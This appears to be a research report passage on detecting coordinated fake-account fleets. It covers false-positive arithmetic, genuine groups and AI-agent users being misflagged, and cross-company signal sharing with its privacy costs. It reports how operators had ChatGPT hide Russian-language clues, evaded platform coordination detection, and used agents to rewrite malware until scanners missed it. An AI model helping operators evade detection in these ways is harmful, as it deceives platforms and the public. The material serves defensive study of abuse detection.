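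### Fans, activists and other genuine groups

Real people often coordinate. Suppose 300 fans of a singer agree in a group chat to post about her new album at eight o'clock on Friday. Their posts will have the same link, hashtag and posting time, and many will use the same suggested sentence. Nearly every detector described above would connect them. People also act alike without planning to. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, give viral trends and memes as examples, and attribute them to shared identity and emotions that spread from person to person.

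Di Marco and colleagues separate coordinated behaviour, which public data can reveal, from coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which also requires evidence that the accounts are fake. In their data on the 2019 British election, an account counts as coordinated if its ties are among the strongest 1%. They note that this does not show whether any of the accounts were inauthentic. Enthusiastic party members who reshare everything their leader posts would also count as coordinated.

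A platform can look at what else the accounts do. The singer's fans probably joined in different years and otherwise post about different things. A fleet for hire may support a candidate in one country this month and attack a religious minority in another the next, because different clients are paying. Few fan clubs do that, although activists often support several causes together. Organising in public also suggests innocence, since a group that announces its plans is not pretending to be a crowd of strangers. Agents could imitate much of this, for instance by giving each persona its own hobbies, but that would take more work than rewording posts.

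Tests of these detectors should include such groups, but often do not. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that testing against randomly chosen users inflates a detector's results, because most people post too little to resemble a campaign. It recommends testing against genuine users who post as often as bots do. One of the datasets that Di Marco and colleagues use goes further by including, for each state-backed operation that a platform had removed, ordinary users who posted with the same hashtags at around the same time. To distinguish those two groups, a detector has to do more than recognise a busy topic.

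The hardest cases are those in which real people's accounts post under central control. In data from the 2018 American midterms, Pacheco and colleagues found that the largest coordinated group on one day had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever somebody died from gun violence. One program wrote the messages and decided when to post them, much as an operator's software would for a fleet, but the users were real people who wanted stricter gun laws. Over a longer period the group had 1,175 accounts. A platform that mistook it for a fleet and closed it automatically could have silenced more than a thousand people.

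## What the error rates mean on a platform of millions

Researchers usually test detectors on samples that contain many fakes. In Facebook's harder test, for example, half the accounts were abusive. On a live platform, a single fleet may make up one in 100,000 accounts, and at that rate even an excellent detector flags more genuine users than fakes.

### A bank and a platform

The two examples below use invented detectors. The first is a bank where 0.19% of accounts are synthetic, which is TransUnion's estimate for American lenders. The second is a platform where one fleet controls 1,000 of 100 million accounts and the rest are genuine.

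| | Bank | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Fabricated accounts | 190 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Fabricated accounts caught | 171 | 900 |
| Genuine accounts flagged | 998 | About 100,000 |
| Precision | 15% | 0.9% |

The platform's detector is one-tenth as likely as the bank's to flag a genuine account, but only about one in 112 of the accounts it flags belongs to the fleet. The bank could telephone all 1,169 of its flagged customers within a few weeks, while the platform would have to investigate about 100,000 accounts to find 900 fakes.

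A flagged account would be at least as likely to be fake as genuine only if the platform wrongly flagged no more than 900 people, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 111,000. Reaching 90% precision would require a rate of one in a million. It is also hard to confirm that a detector is this accurate. If it flags none of 10,000 genuine accounts in a test, the platform can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 111,000, the platform would have to test about 333,000 accounts without a false flag and be sure that all of them were genuine.

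Real platforms have more than one fleet. Meta (2026) estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. If 5% of the example's 100 million accounts were fake, a detector with the same error rates would catch 4.5 million fakes and flag 95,000 genuine users, a precision of 98%. That would be excellent for clearing out spam, but it would be almost no help in judging whether the detector can find the 1,000-account fleet, because the detector could miss every account in it and its overall recall would still round to 90%.

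### What five signals add

A platform can do better by combining several kinds of evidence and updating the odds with each signal, as Facebook's PreAttacK does with each friend request. In the platform example, the odds that a random account belongs to the fleet start at 1 to 99,999. Each independent signal that is ten times as common among fleet accounts as among genuine ones multiplies those odds by ten.

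| Signals an account shows | Odds that it belongs to the fleet | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99,999 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 10 to 99,999 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99,999 | 1% |
| 5 | 100,000 to 99,999 | 50% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 to 99,999 | 91% |
| 7 | 10,000,000 to 99,999 | 99% |

The first row shows the odds before the platform has looked at any signal. The five signals might be how an account registered, which network it uses, whom it befriends, when it is active and what it posts about. Each would be weak evidence alone, but together they bring the odds to about even.

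Requiring all five signals also lowers recall. If each signal appears in 90% of the fleet's accounts and 9% of genuine ones, only 59% of the fleet will show all five. The platform would catch about 590 fakes and wrongly flag about 590 genuine users, whereas the single detector would catch 900 fakes and wrongly flag 100,000 genuine users. A model that gives partial credit for three or four signals would catch more of the fleet but also flag more genuine users.

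### Signals with a common cause

Like the Mexican engineer's five odd details at the bank, these signals may all have one cause, and on a platform the resulting mistake can affect hundreds of people at once. For example, pupils at a boarding school share a network, may register in the same week of September, befriend each other, go online when lessons end and post about the same football match, all because they attend the same school.

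If one genuine user in a thousand belongs to a household, school or workplace like this and shows all five signals, the platform would wrongly flag about 100,600 people instead of 590, and precision would fall from 50% to 0.6%. The five signals together would multiply the odds by only about 590 instead of 100,000. Testing each signal separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still appear in roughly 9% of genuine accounts.

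The remedy is to count how often the signals occur together among accounts known to be genuine, including accounts from schools, shelters and large families. A model trained on all the signals at once, like Facebook's, can learn some of these patterns, but not from groups that are missing from its training data or mislabelled as fake.

When a detector that judges whole groups makes a mistake, it affects every account in the group. Suppose a platform closes 20 groups. Nineteen are fleets of 40 accounts each, and one is a school with 600 pupils. The platform was right about 95% of the groups but only 56% of the accounts. Its false-positive rate would be 600 in 100 million, or about 1 in 167,000, which is lower than the rate needed for even odds. But every pupil has lost their account, and the friends who might have vouched for them have lost theirs too.

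Something like this may have happened in Japan in September 2026, when many users reported that X had suspended them for deceptive behaviour. Funaki (2026), in the Japanese report *Xで偽装行為を理由に凍結祭りが発生、時間経過で解除の報告も（2026年9月）*, noticed that many of the complaints came from people who use their accounts to swap merchandise. These accounts probably resemble each other because they make similar offers to strangers. X gave no explanation, and Funaki could only suggest that the company had updated its automatic spam detection.

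A platform can reduce this harm by removing an operator's accounts without removing the community around them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced a policy change meant to let genuine communities, Pages and groups stay up when an influence operation has targeted, managed or co-opted them. This matters when fleets join real groups, but the platform still has to work out which members are real.

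### The error rates that platforms publish

In the same announcement, Meta published its worldwide precision for the first time. More than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one in ten was a mistake. These figures cover pieces of content, such as posts, not accounts, so they don't measure how often Meta wrongly closes an account, let alone how often it mistakes a genuine group for a fleet.

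Meta also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced. This is compatible with the one in ten figure, which is a share of only the content Meta removed. Even a small error rate produces many mistakes at this scale. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that the company counted more than 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in that quarter.

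Precision has since changed little on Facebook and improved on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% and 92% respectively for the first half of 2026. An average over months can hide a brief rise in errors. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of mistaken removals for "a very brief period" at the end of 2025.

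Meta measures precision by having reviewers recheck a sample of removed content and decide whether it broke the rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may judge the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. This should work well for nudity or threats, which a reviewer can see, but less well for a fleet, because a single post doesn't show who controls the account.

The overall figure also depends mostly on spam. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. If a platform were right about 92% of 300 million spam removals and only half of 5 million other removals, its overall precision would still be 91%. Meta therefore measures precision separately for each kind of violation before it estimates the number of mistakes. The useful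 rates here would be those for fake accounts and influence operations, but the headline figures do not include them.

Meta reports that it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. If 99.9% of the fourth-quarter closures were correct, 1.1 million would have been mistakes. Most of these would probably have affected new users, but some would have affected established ones. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes people who lost Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and often could appeal only to another AI system. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, has for the first time taken up the company's approach to disabling accounts, so better figures may follow.

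Academic researchers ran into the same problem with bot scores. Botometer, a public tool from Indiana University, rated how closely a Twitter account resembled a bot, and many studies counted every account above some score as a bot. In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) collected three months of scores for 4,134 accounts already known to be bots or people. The tool mistook people for bots and bots for people, and it was less reliable in German than in English. Scores also changed over time, so the same account could be classified as a person in one study and a bot in another. Many estimates of how many bots had joined a political debate must therefore have included real people. These results describe an old tool on a platform that has since changed, but it is still easy to make the mistake of counting every account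 with a high score as a bot.

### Why nobody knows the recall

A platform can't count the fake accounts it missed, and checking a random sample of unflagged accounts would not help much. In the platform example, reviewers would have to examine 100,000 accounts on average to come across one from the fleet, and they would then have to recognise it.

Reports on influence operations cover only the networks that somebody caught, so they can distort comparisons as well as totals. Meta names Russia, Iran and China as the three leading sources of foreign influence operations. That is probably right, given what intelligence agencies and outside researchers have found, but Meta's removals alone could not establish it. If one country ran 30 careless networks and Meta caught 15, while another ran 60 careful ones and Meta caught 6, the first would look like the bigger source.

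Trends are just as hard to interpret. Facebook closed almost 60% more fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before, which could mean that detection improved or that more people tried to register fakes. More attempts seem likelier, because Meta's estimate of the share of active accounts that are fake also rose. That estimate is the closest published figure to a count of missed fakes, but it must also omit any persona that Meta's reviewers mistake for a real person.

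A test fleet run by the platform's own staff would measure recall more directly, provided the people who run the detector don't know about it. If the detector catches 120 of 200 planted accounts, its measured recall is 60%, with the usual statistical margin of about seven percentage points either way. But that margin assumes 200 independent tests. If the same software ran all 200 accounts, a single flaw might have exposed most of them, so the platform has in effect tested only one fleet. Ten fleets built by separate teams would be a better test, but if the detector caught six of them, its true recall on such fleets could still be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

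Another method, which biologists use to count animals, estimates the total by comparing two separate searches. Suppose the platform's detector finds 60 fake accounts, outside investigators find 50, and 30 accounts are on both lists. The detector found 30 of the investigators' 50, or 60%, so its 60 accounts are probably about 60% of the total, which would be about 100. This works only if the searches are independent. If both mainly find carelessly run fleets, another hundred accounts in carefully run fleets could exist without changing the estimate.

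### Measuring false links

When a detector links accounts, the platform also needs to know how many of the links are wrong. Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, developed a way to estimate this for medical and survey records, where researchers often have to match people without a common identity number. They add invented records that resemble the real ones but belong to nobody. Any link between a real record and an invented one must be false. The estimate is:

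share of false links = (links to invented records × real records ÷ invented records) ÷ links between real records

For example, a platform might add 10,000 invented accounts to a file of 100,000 real ones. If its software makes 40 links to the invented accounts, it has probably made about 400 false links among the real ones. If it made 5,000 links between real accounts in total, about 8% of them are wrong.

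Robach and colleagues tested the method on an Italian household survey for which they knew the correct matches. They ran three linking programs to match people between two years of the survey using only sex, birth year, region, marital status and education.

| Program | True share of false links | Estimate from invented records | Estimate from the program's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRL | 23% | About 20% | Not available |
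| FastLink | 70% | About 64% | About 13% |
| FlexRL | 42% | About 43% | About 32% |

Based on FastLink's probabilities, about one link in eight should have been false, but more than two in three were. A platform that relies on its model's confidence scores could underestimate its false links in the same way. However, accuracy depends as much on the details available as on the software. When Robach and colleagues matched siblings in a Dutch birth register by their mother's birth date, the children's birth dates and the postal code, they estimated that no more than 1% of the links were false.

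The method would need some adapting for social media. It suits details that many people share, such as a region or a phone model. It suits a unique device number less well, because an invented account would either copy a real device's number and always produce a link, or have a new number and never produce one. Invented accounts created one at a time also wouldn't imitate the accounts of a whole school, so they could miss the worst kind of grouping error. The method estimates only false links, not missed ones, which Robach and colleagues consider harder to estimate because two records of the same person may differ after a typing error or a change of address.

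### Genuine users with AI agents

Since September 2026, a growing number of genuine users have let an AI agent act through their accounts. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's Muse agent in its first six weeks, and that a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, so most of these agents were probably not posting on social media.

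OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They can also sign in to websites with passwords the user has stored (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). On 2 December, OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they are now available worldwide. OpenAI has not said how many people use them. Since they come with paid plans, a rough upper limit is ChatGPT's total number of paying subscribers, which has passed 100 million (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*).

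These agents make automation a much weaker sign of a fleet. If every fleet account is automated and one genuine user in a thousand automates an account, detecting automation multiplies the odds that an account belongs to a fleet by 1,000. If one genuine user in ten does, the odds rise only tenfold. On the example's platform, if 2% of genuine users used agents to run their accounts, a perfect detector of automation would flag two million of them along with the fleet's 1,000 accounts.

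This has already caused mistakes. On 17 October 2026, a little over two weeks before the midterm elections, Instagram suspended the No Kings Coalition's account during the group's nationwide demonstrations. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026), a tool from Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags through the account at about four times the normal rate. Meta said this activity, which was in fact automated, "resembled automated bot traffic". An automated review recognised the mistake about an hour later, and Meta apologised. In an opinion piece, *‘No Kings’ Means You, Too, Mark Zuckerberg*, Figliuzzi (2026) says that several organisers' pages also went down. If so, one tool's reading speed may have taken down more than one account, but it is unclear from Meta's explanation whether its system had linked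 them.

Meta's systems have also wrongly flagged Meta's own agent as an intruder. Joe Thomas, who sells epoxy countertops in South Carolina, gave his Muse agent access to his business's Facebook pages, and it made and posted AI-generated videos there. *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta disabled the accounts because it suspected a hacker. Handing an account to an agent can leave the same traces as a theft or a sale. Thomas got his accounts back about a week later, after a senator's office stepped in. His lawsuit claims that he lost at least $25,000 of work.

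Common control is still a useful sign, because each of these agents acts for a different customer. But a platform must not mistake the provider for the controller. If a company runs a million customers' agents on its own servers, the agents may all connect from the same few internet addresses with identical browsers. The provider could tell platforms which traffic comes from its agents, so platforms could give those shared details little weight. That would prevent some mistakes, but it wouldn't prove that the customers are independent, since a fleet operator could buy a thousand $20 subscriptions for $20,000 a month.

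### How strong a response the evidence allows

Whether a platform should act on a flag depends on the harm of being wrong as well as the chance. Acting does more good than harm if the chance that the account is fake exceeds this minimum:

minimum chance = harm if the account is genuine ÷ (harm if it is genuine + benefit if it is fake)

The next table uses invented values. Different people would choose different ones, but few would put the responses in another order.

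| Response | Harm if genuine, compared with benefit if fake | Minimum chance that the account is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a quick check | 1 to 200 | 0.5% |
| Show the account's posts to fewer people | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Close the account, with a working appeal | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Close the account for good | 200 to 1 | 99.5% |

The minimum confidence for closing an account applies to each account, not to the average across all flagged accounts. If a platform is certain about 900 accounts and has an even chance of being right about each of 100 more, its expected precision is 95%, but it shouldn't close those 100.

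The 0.9% precision in the platform example justifies only the quick check. X began using one in October 2026. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes it as a test of whether a human runs a suspect profile. X says "unusual or automated-looking activity" can trigger it, as quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). A genuine user with an AI agent should be able to pass, so the check is a much better response than suspension.

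A platform could then escalate in stages. Suppose it sends the check to all 100,900 flagged accounts, and 95% of genuine users pass but only 20% of the fleet's accounts do. That leaves 5,000 genuine accounts and 720 fakes, a precision of about 13%. At ten minutes each, investigators could review them in roughly 950 hours. If they recognise 90% of the fakes and misjudge 1% of the genuine users, the platform will close 648 fakes and 50 genuine accounts, a precision of 93%. Closing every flagged account at the start would have closed 100,000 genuine ones.

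The check is the weak point in this plan. One employee who spends a minute on each account could pass it for all 1,000 in about 17 hours, unless the platform compares faces across accounts. The check would still slow down an operator who expected to leave everything to agents, and 1,000 passes in two working days might form a pattern the platform could detect.

Appeals can correct the remaining mistakes if the reviewer has evidence that the detector lacked. A second model given the same signals will probably reach the same wrong answer. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) describes a Toronto woman who lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and her Instagram accounts in a single day. She appealed, and within minutes Meta told her the case was closed and she could not appeal again.

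## What companies gain by pooling signals, and the cost in privacy

When an operator spreads a fleet over several services, each platform sees only its own part. An AI provider's model may have helped write the posts, and a bank may hold the account that pays for the advertisements, but neither company sees what the personas do on the platforms. Companies can combine what they know through signal sharing, which means exchanging identifiers or patterns tied to suspected abuse. Sharing can also spread one company's mistake to many others, and link facts about real people that they had deliberately kept separate. Banks have shared signals under detailed laws for years, while platforms are still working out how to do it.

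### What the law lets banks share

American banks share signals under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, an anti-terrorism law from 2001. The section lets registered financial institutions exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorism, and protects them from liability for sharing it and for not telling the person concerned.

Banks long hesitated to use this route for fraud. In June 2026, the U.S. Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) advised that a suspicion of fraud is enough to justify sharing, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026), a law firm's client alert. Banks may share personal details and details of attempted transactions in real time, even with a bank that has never dealt with the person. A bank that turns down Martin Hale, the synthetic identity with a child's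 Social Security number, can therefore warn other lenders before he applies to them. The Treasury's examples of what to share include internet addresses and "multiple accounts with the same or similar identifying information", so the guidance allows linkage across banks. Compliance Alliance's *Heard it Through the FI Portal* adds device identifiers and locations to these examples.

The legal protection may be weaker than the guidance suggests. Daniel Stipano, a former federal bank regulator, warns in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that the statute protects sharing about money laundering, not fraud, and that no court has ruled on FinCEN's interpretation. A later administration could also rewrite the guidance.

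The European Union's rule is narrower and has more safeguards. *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing* (2024), Article 75 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, lets banks and other regulated firms form partnerships to share information. Members may share information only about certain customers, mainly those who present a higher risk or whose risk they can't judge without more information. A supervisor must check each partnership before it starts. Members must log every exchange, and may share an AI system's output only if people have adequately overseen it. The EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, says the article will apply from 10 July 2027.

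Singapore's COSMIC platform has connected six large banks since April 2024. A bank may share a customer's details only when the customer shows enough warning signs to meet a set threshold, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*. COSMIC first targeted the misuse of companies and trade finance and the financing of weapons of mass destruction, so it was not designed to find synthetic identities. Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) reports that COSMIC will add more banks and cover other risks over the next two years.

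Britain has a broader shared list, the National Fraud Database, run by the non-profit Cifas. Banks, insurers, phone companies and other members report people they believe have committed fraud. A report, known as a marker, can stay on the database for six years, and other members can see it when the person applies to them.

### What banks gain

Published results from working systems mostly cover what banks did with the shared information. Fintech News Singapore reports that COSMIC led banks to file additional suspicious transaction reports and close "a significant number of suspicious customer accounts", but it does not say how many of those accounts belonged to honest customers. Singapore's central bank says it is balancing wider sharing against "undue de-risking", in which banks drop legitimate customers who look risky.

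The most detailed figures come from simulations. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* tested four ways of pooling simulated data to find money launderers. The Hub is a research arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. Its *Project Aurora Phase 2* describes the simulated data as covering 29 financial institutions in six countries and more than 155,000 accounts.

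| What the simulated banks shared | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data, on one server for all countries | About 75% | 80% |
| Protected data within each country, and model updates between countries | 70% | More than 75% |
| Protected data, on a separate server in each country | About 60% | Similar to the two rows above |
| Model updates only | Between 60% and 70% | 40% |

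To protect their data, the banks encrypted account identifiers in a form that a computer could process without decrypting them, and added random noise to the transactions. In federated learning, each bank trains a shared model on its own customers' data and passes on only the resulting changes to the model, called a "model update". This keeps the transactions at each bank, but it detected fewer of the connections between launderers at different banks.

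Aurora's best pooling arrangement found three times as many launderers as banks working alone. Some of that improvement must have come from better software rather than pooling, because the pooled arrangements used machine learning while the banks working alone used fixed rules.

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a later simulation with the Bank of England, allows a fairer comparison. It covered 1.8 million invented accounts, about 1% of which were involved in money laundering. Banks working alone found 44% of those accounts. A payment system, which can follow money between banks but knows less about each customer, found 39%. When the banks also used the payment system's findings, they caught 12% more than they had alone.

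Every detector in this comparison flagged 1% of accounts, roughly the share that were illicit. If the tested accounts had the same share of illicit accounts, the banks would have caught about 7,900 of 18,000 alone and 8,900 with pooling. Even with pooling, about 9,100 of the 18,000 flags would have fallen on innocent customers. Pooling helped more with unfamiliar kinds of laundering, where the improvement was 26%, and it doubled the detector's accuracy on some complex schemes spread over several banks.

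Hertha's results also depended on training the models with confirmed past cases, and models without them did far worse. This is discouraging for platforms, which have few confirmed examples of careful, long-lived fleets. Simulations also don't show how real criminals would react to pooling. The BIS Innovation Hub announced in July 2025 that Aurora's second phase would include real-world trials.

### Pooling among platforms and their partners

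Platforms have no equivalent of Article 75, but they already share many signals. Meta exchanges signals with more than 95 partners through ThreatExchange, its own system for companies, and the Global Signal Exchange, which governments also use. It uses both for its Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange (FIRE), a programme in which companies tell each other about suspected fraud. Meta says the exchanges have led directly to the removal of hundreds of thousands of scam links, accounts and other assets.

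A small tip can lead to a large network, as three cases from Meta's August 2026 report show.

| What Meta received | Who sent it | What Meta removed |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses linked to fraud | National Elder Fraud Coordination Center | More than 2,000 accounts |
| An initial set of advertising accounts | A FIRE partner | More than 10,000 assets |
| Information about a fake research institute | OpenAI | 24 accounts and Pages |

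The email addresses were useful because the accounts had done little wrong on Facebook or Instagram. The operators, mainly in Ghana and Nigeria, used the accounts to meet people in the West African diaspora, then moved the conversation elsewhere. The centre's information let Meta close the accounts while the scammers were still making contact.

A good tip raises the share of fake accounts among those that investigators check, which reduces false alarms. However, Meta does not publish how many of its partners' tips turn out to be wrong.

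In the second case, Meta also passed information back to its partners. The advertisements promised older Americans government benefits and sent them to scam websites. After removing the network, Meta blocked the websites and shared their addresses. Sharing a scam website's address reveals almost nothing about genuine users, whereas sharing an email address can identify a person who has done nothing wrong.

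Companies can also coordinate their actions. During a joint operation against scam centres in May 2026, Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and groups. Microsoft suspended about 20,000 accounts, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase froze more than $3 million, and SpaceX cut off thousands of satellite internet kits. Thai police arrested 63 people. An operator can quickly replace a Facebook account, but it is much harder to recover from losing accounts, money and internet access in the same week.

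All of these examples except the fake institute concern fraud. Fraud suits pooling because victims lose money, and many complain to a bank, the police or an elder-fraud centre. Political personas seldom give anyone such a reason to complain, so platforms looking for them will get fewer useful tips from the public and depend more on companies that have seen another part of the operation.

### What an AI provider can see

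An AI provider sometimes sees the operator's intentions, which a platform can only infer. One example is the International Burke Institute, the fake research institute in the table. It claimed to be an expert community in Israel, and its "sovereignty" index favoured Russia.

OpenAI found that ChatGPT users promoting the institute wrote their prompts in Russian, requested comments mostly in English, and told the model to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. A LinkedIn user would have seen only the English comment. One operator also had ChatGPT make logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States and other countries, then repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels in Russian. Those requests linked channels that appeared to have different owners.

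OpenAI then examined the institute's public website. In a sample of 36 articles, 34 were copied from elsewhere. The site credited an article on migration to an Australian professor of food science. Another article called a German government the "Svetofor coalition", probably because of machine translation. Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several related languages. These clues were all public, but OpenAI had a reason to look for them because it had seen the prompts.

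OpenAI had only part of the evidence. Its models had not written the institute's articles or country reports, and it could not determine the role of several real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute at conferences. After reviewing OpenAI's information, Meta found AI-generated videos of the institute's nonexistent analysts and about $6,400 of advertising, paid for in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Meta removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts.

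The Pages had only about 200 followers, and so did the Instagram accounts. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt considers the operation notable for what it built, despite its small reach. Its small size makes it interesting for detection, because a general detector would struggle to pick out 24 assets among billions of accounts. Meta found them because another company told it where to look.

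Operators may reveal their plans to an AI provider. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that the operators of "Data Center Bandwagon", a campaign against American data centres, had asked ChatGPT to edit their internal work reports. The reports described building trustworthy personas around daily life, keeping backup accounts, and running accounts separately so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. The operators also asked for code to automate logins. Such reports are much stronger evidence of common control than similar posting times, because the operators themselves describe the arrangement.

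However, a provider's own data covers only the use of its models. In the other campaign that OpenAI exposed in June, a related group of X accounts falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. None seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI connected them to the campaign through public behaviour, such as reposting the campaign's accounts and quoting the same post within a few hours. X appeared to have suspended, without OpenAI's help, the accounts that quoted the post.

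Anthropic is similarly placed to observe people who misuse Claude. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including influence operations, and says the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. In one espionage case, a group that Anthropic links to Russia had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rewrite it until the products no longer did. Anthropic could observe the whole cycle of testing and rewriting, while each security company would have seen only another unfamiliar file.

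Persona operators could copy this approach by having agents study which accounts a platform suspends and change the rest. If they did, lists of known signals would go out of date faster, and partners would have to exchange them within hours instead of weeks. Information about how the operator works might stay useful longer.

Operators also move between models, so providers gain from each other's findings. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that a public report by Anthropic allowed OpenAI to connect an influence operation to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Public reports can help every company, including small ones outside any partnership, but they also show operators how their campaigns were detected.

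None of this helps against operators who run open-weight models on their own computers, as those behind the September 2026 campaigns did. OpenAI says China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises locally run Chinese models, and the company does not know why the two campaigns in its June report used ChatGPT instead. Providers will probably keep catching operators who are careless or prefer the best closed models. An operator who rents servers to run an open-weight model still leaves a customer record with the hosting company, but that company would not normally read the model's output.

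What the provider can see also puts privacy at risk. Suppose the civil servant who reports corruption anonymously asks a chatbot to correct her posts, and pays for it with her own card. The provider now has both her name and her anonymous posts, even if she used a separate phone for the anonymous account. A provider that automatically sent platforms every suspicious draft could expose her. Sharing drafts only after an investigator has found evidence of a fleet would greatly reduce that risk, but the investigator might still have to read her conversations.

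### When a wrong flag travels

A mistake by one company can lead others to turn the same person away. Suppose a British student lets a friend receive a payment through his bank account, and the money turns out to be stolen. The bank closes the account and files a fraud marker with Cifas. Other banks then refuse him an account, and he may learn of the marker only after several refusals. Whether he committed fraud depends on what he knew, which the payment record does not show.

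Cifas requires its members to have reasonable grounds for believing that fraud took place, and evidence clear enough to support a report to the police. If the student disputes the marker and the bank refuses to remove it, he can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free service that settles disputes between customers and financial firms. The ombudsman has upheld such complaints and told banks to remove markers that the evidence did not justify. Banks therefore do make this mistake, but we can't estimate how often from the complaints, because people who know they were wrongly marked are more likely to complain, while others never learn about the marker or give up.

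Shared flags can also seem to confirm each other. If two companies each wrongly flag 1% of genuine users, and their mistakes are independent, only about one genuine user in 10,000 will get both flags. If the second company copies the first company's flags, one in 100 will. A third company that sees both flags could easily take them for strong evidence if it doesn't know that the second was copied.

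Article 75 guards against this better than most arrangements. A bank must assess a partner's information itself before using it to make a decision that affects a customer. If the bank then refuses or drops the customer, it must record that the information came from the partnership. Singapore takes a similar approach. The Edge Singapore reports that banks should not end a customer relationship solely because of information from COSMIC, even if the customer is on its watchlist. Meta says it investigates the tips it receives, but its report describes no equivalent rule for partners that receive its tips.

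A flag may also be accurate about an account but wrong about its owner. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone who blamed the key's owner would have accused a victim. Meta removed a Russian influence network that used both hacked and fake accounts to run its Pages. If Meta reported all those accounts to its partners as "operators", some real people would have to clear their names at companies they might never have heard of.

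Companies could limit the damage by attaching the source and an expiry date to each flag, and by sending corrections to everyone who received it. Corrections are harder to organise than flags because each recipient may have already acted on the flag, combined it with other data, or used it to train a detector. Deleting the flag from a shared list does not remove what a detector has learned from it.

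### Exposing people who use pseudonyms

Pooling signals across companies endangers pseudonymous users more than linking accounts within one platform does. Even if a civil servant keeps her named account on Facebook and her anonymous one on X, the companies can connect the two by comparing phone numbers.

She could use two phones, but a few harmless facts mentioned in her posts over several years might still identify her, even in a city of two million people.

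| What she has mentioned | Share of people it fits | People who fit everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| The city she lives in | – | 2,000,000 |
| Working for the government | 1 in 50 | 40,000 |
| Having twins | 1 in 80 | 500 |
| Keeping bees | 1 in 250 | 2 |

The shares are invented and the calculation treats the facts as unrelated, but it shows how quickly ordinary details can narrow a search. A person used to have to read years of posts to find such details, so most people were protected because finding them wasn't worth the effort. A language model can read the same posts in minutes, and do so for thousands of accounts. It may also confidently name the wrong beekeeper, who would then have to prove that she did not write the posts.

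A detector that can recognise one operator behind forty differently written personas may also recognise an ordinary user behind two accounts. If a platform compares every account with every other and stores the results, it creates a record of which pseudonyms belong to the same user. It can reduce this danger by comparing only accounts already under investigation and discarding links that do not lead to a fleet.

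Such a directory would attract thieves. Anthropic's report describes how criminals who broke into one software company obtained data from about 200 of its business customers. In another case, a single break-in exposed data from thousands of organisations. Pooling signals creates the same weakness, because a thief who breaks into one place can learn what many companies know.

Companies and governments may also find new uses for the links. After removing terrorist networks in Pakistan, Meta used its records of who had been connected to them to send warnings to about 130,000 younger users, to keep them from being recruited. It set the threshold low so that even people with very weak connections would get the message. Meta does not say that it gave their names to anyone, but closing about 2,000 assets had produced a list of about 130,000 people whom somebody could associate with terrorism, most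 of whom may have done no more than accept a friend request.

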